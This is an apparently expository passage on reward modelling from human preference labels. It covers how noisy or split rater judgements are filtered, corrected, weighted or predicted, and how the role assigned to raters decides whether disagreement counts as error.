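Filtering for unanimity among three raters triples every reward difference, because the odds of three votes for A against three for B are the cube of the odds for one vote. If every pair is filtered this way, only the unit changes, but if some pairs have three raters and others one, their differences end up in different units. Smoothing and correction are both common remedies for noisy labels, but smoothing compresses large differences while correction stretches them. With correction, once A wins at least 90% of the labels, the learned difference grows for as long as training runs.

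Recent work on noisy preferences mostly measures whether a model ranks responses correctly, rather than how well it estimates the size of the difference between them. In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li (2025) analyse labels flipped at a constant rate and errors that become rarer as the reward difference grows. They prove that with enough well-separated data, a model trained on either kind of noise will rarely rank a new pair wrongly, even at flip rates approaching 50%. The results for the two kinds are almost the same because the measure counts only which response wins. Estimating the size of the difference requires treating them in opposite ways, because errors that depend on the difference carry information about its size, whereas constant flips obscure it.

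*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) comes closer to testing whether the size of the difference matters. Its labels record which of two preferences is stronger. The researchers flipped these labels either uniformly or more often when the two preferences were close in strength, and they report that their method was robust to both kinds of noise. This is encouraging for labels that rank preferences by strength, but the noise came from a formula, not from human raters. Afsharrad and colleagues also corrupted their labels artificially, and did so without regard to the reward difference.

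A more flexible approach estimates a separate flip probability for each pair. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) does this with a neural network that takes account of the content and the relation between the two responses. It assumes that raters' intentions follow the Bradley–Terry model and that distraction or tampering then reverses some labels. It is hard to tell from the labels whether a near-even split reflects a small reward difference or frequent flips. If A wins 55% of the labels on some type of pair, the reward difference may be 0.2 with no flips, or 5.0 with a flip rate of 45%. Choosing between these explanations requires an assumption about which pairs are prone to flips.

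Weighting pairs avoids the need to estimate a flip rate. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) presents GAPO, a method that gives less weight to pairs with a large gap by its own measure, because mislabelled pairs are common among them. The researchers flipped labels either at random or by length, the latter to imitate raters who favour short responses. When length-based flips reached 20%, a rival method that models noise explicitly did worse than ordinary DPO, while GAPO's accuracy declined slowly. This favours weighting when the form of the noise is unknown. But the experiment treats a preference for short responses as an error, even though length was the largest category of disagreement in Zhang and colleagues' data.

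*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves that, for preference pairs, unequal flip rates in the two directions are equivalent to equal ones, because a developer can swap the two responses and reverse the label. This helps with a rater who favours whichever response comes first. It can't remove a bias towards a feature of the text, such as length, because that feature moves with the response when the developer swaps the pair.

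Developers can also weight raters by their reliability. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024) reviews methods that replace a simple majority vote, which treats all raters as equally reliable. The best-known is the Dawid–Skene model of the 1970s, which estimates how often each rater gives each label for each true answer. Suppose one rater is right 90% of the time, two others are right 60% of the time, and answers A and B start out equally likely. If the first rater says A and the other two say B, A has an 80% chance of being right, even though B wins the majority vote.

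This model needs a table of 49 probabilities per rater for a seven-label menu, and most HelpSteer3 raters must have given fewer than 49 labels. The model also assumes that each item has a true label. If 70% of raters like warm notes and 30% like short ones, it will tend to classify the 30% as unreliable and discount their labels, even if each of them is perfectly consistent. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that an objective truth doesn't always exist, for instance in judgements of art.

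### Training on the split itself

The remaining option is to predict the split. In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) did this with a margin that depends on agreement. For each training pair, they sampled ten judgements from the language model Llama 3 70B as a cheap stand-in for several human raters. A 10–0 vote gives a margin of 1, an 8–2 vote 0.6 and a 5–5 vote 0. The margin enters the loss as it did for Llama 2.

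For the test, three people looked at 150 pairs and estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each response. On pairs from datasets the reward model had trained on, the correlation between its predictions and these estimates barely changed, from 0.73 to 0.75. On pairs from two other datasets, it rose from 0.38 to 0.49. There were only 50 such pairs, so the gain could be chance. A weakness of the loss is that nothing in training directly reduces the reward difference for a contested pair. Such a pair gets a margin of 0, so it keeps the ordinary loss and its original one-sided label.

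Zhang and colleagues instead trained reward models to predict the full spread of labels. Their model gives each response an average reward and a standard deviation, so the difference between two responses' rewards follows a normal curve. Fixed thresholds divide that curve into labels, with a difference within ±0.5 counted as a tie and one beyond ±1.5 as a significant preference. Giving each response its own standard deviation in effect restores the unequal dispersions of Thurstone's full law. Training also includes his correlation term, estimated from how many raters called a tie.

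Consider the model's predictions for two responses with equal average rewards, ignoring the correlation. If each response's reward has a standard deviation of 0.3, the model predicts 76% ties and almost no significant preferences. If each has a standard deviation of 1.5, it predicts 19% ties and a significant preference 24% of the time in each direction.

The new model was about as accurate as the Bradley–Terry model at picking the preferred response (66.4% versus 66.3% on MultiPref), but better at spotting strongly contested pairs. Given one contested pair and one other pair at random, it ranked the contested pair as more divisive 61.5% of the time, compared with 45.8% for the Bradley–Terry model and 50% for guessing. On HelpSteer2, a variant that predicts the distribution of five-point scores reached 64.8%. These gains are modest, and a developer who removed every pair such a model flagged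 would also remove many undisputed ones.

The standard deviation also has no effect on the final AI system unless the developer uses it, and ordinary reinforcement learning would use only the average reward. Zhang and colleagues suggest removing contested pairs or handling them separately, for example by training the system to ask what the user wants, but they tested the reward models and not systems trained with them.

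### Whose boundary counts

Whether disagreement between raters is an error depends on what the developer wanted from them. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles. A rater may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to judge. She may give evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or she may hold authority as a member of a representative group that is entitled to decide how the system behaves.

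If raters extend the designers' judgement, the boundary between "slightly better" and "better" lies wherever the designers would put it. A rater who uses a different threshold is mistaken, even if she applies it consistently, and the designers can correct her with examples or drop her labels. Coyne's main example of this approach is OpenAI's InstructGPT. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the system to their own preferences, and they selected raters partly for agreement with them.

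If raters give evidence about a fact, such as whether a dose is safe, disagreement is again mostly error, and a vote or a Dawid–Skene model is a sensible way to handle it. When raters instead give evidence about a community's standards, the share on each side is what the developer wants to know. Coyne argues that in that case the developer should keep the share and shouldn't use agreement between raters as a measure of quality. By that standard, MultiPref's low agreement (a weighted kappa of 0.27) would not in itself be a fault.

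If labels count because raters have the authority to decide where the boundary lies, removing a dissenting label takes away a rater's vote. Majority rule may still be legitimate on grounds of fairness, but not on the grounds that the majority is more likely to be right.

Coyne recommends giving raters different roles for different questions. Their judgments should serve as evidence about the facts when the question is factual accuracy, and as evidence about community standards when it is offensiveness. On political controversies, raters should have authority over how the model responds. Style should mostly be up to the designers, who have an interest in how their product addresses people.

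This complicates the conclusion Zhang and colleagues draw from their categories. They may be right that splits over length and format reflect sincere preferences, but a company that has decided on short answers can recognize those preferences and still overrule half its raters, because the split is irrelevant to its purpose. It is more worrying when a developer who wants to serve a varied public selects raters for agreement and filters out the splits, because this discards the evidence of how varied that public is.

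Many guidelines don't tell raters which role they have. Coyne points out that a rater asked for outputs that are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" can't tell whether to apply company policy, her own view or her community's. Some disagreement may therefore arise because raters are answering different questions, and processing the labels afterwards can't fix that. Changing the guideline would take little work. For the thank-you notes, "Which note would our style guide favour?" and "Which note would you rather send?" are both clear questions, but disagreement among raters indicates an error only on the first.

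The roles also limit what existing datasets can support. For raters to have authority, they must be a random or representative group, and the developer must usually agree to be bound by their decisions. A supplier's contractors don't meet that condition. They also aren't a random sample of a chatbot's users, so if 62% of them prefer the warm note, the share among users could be quite different.
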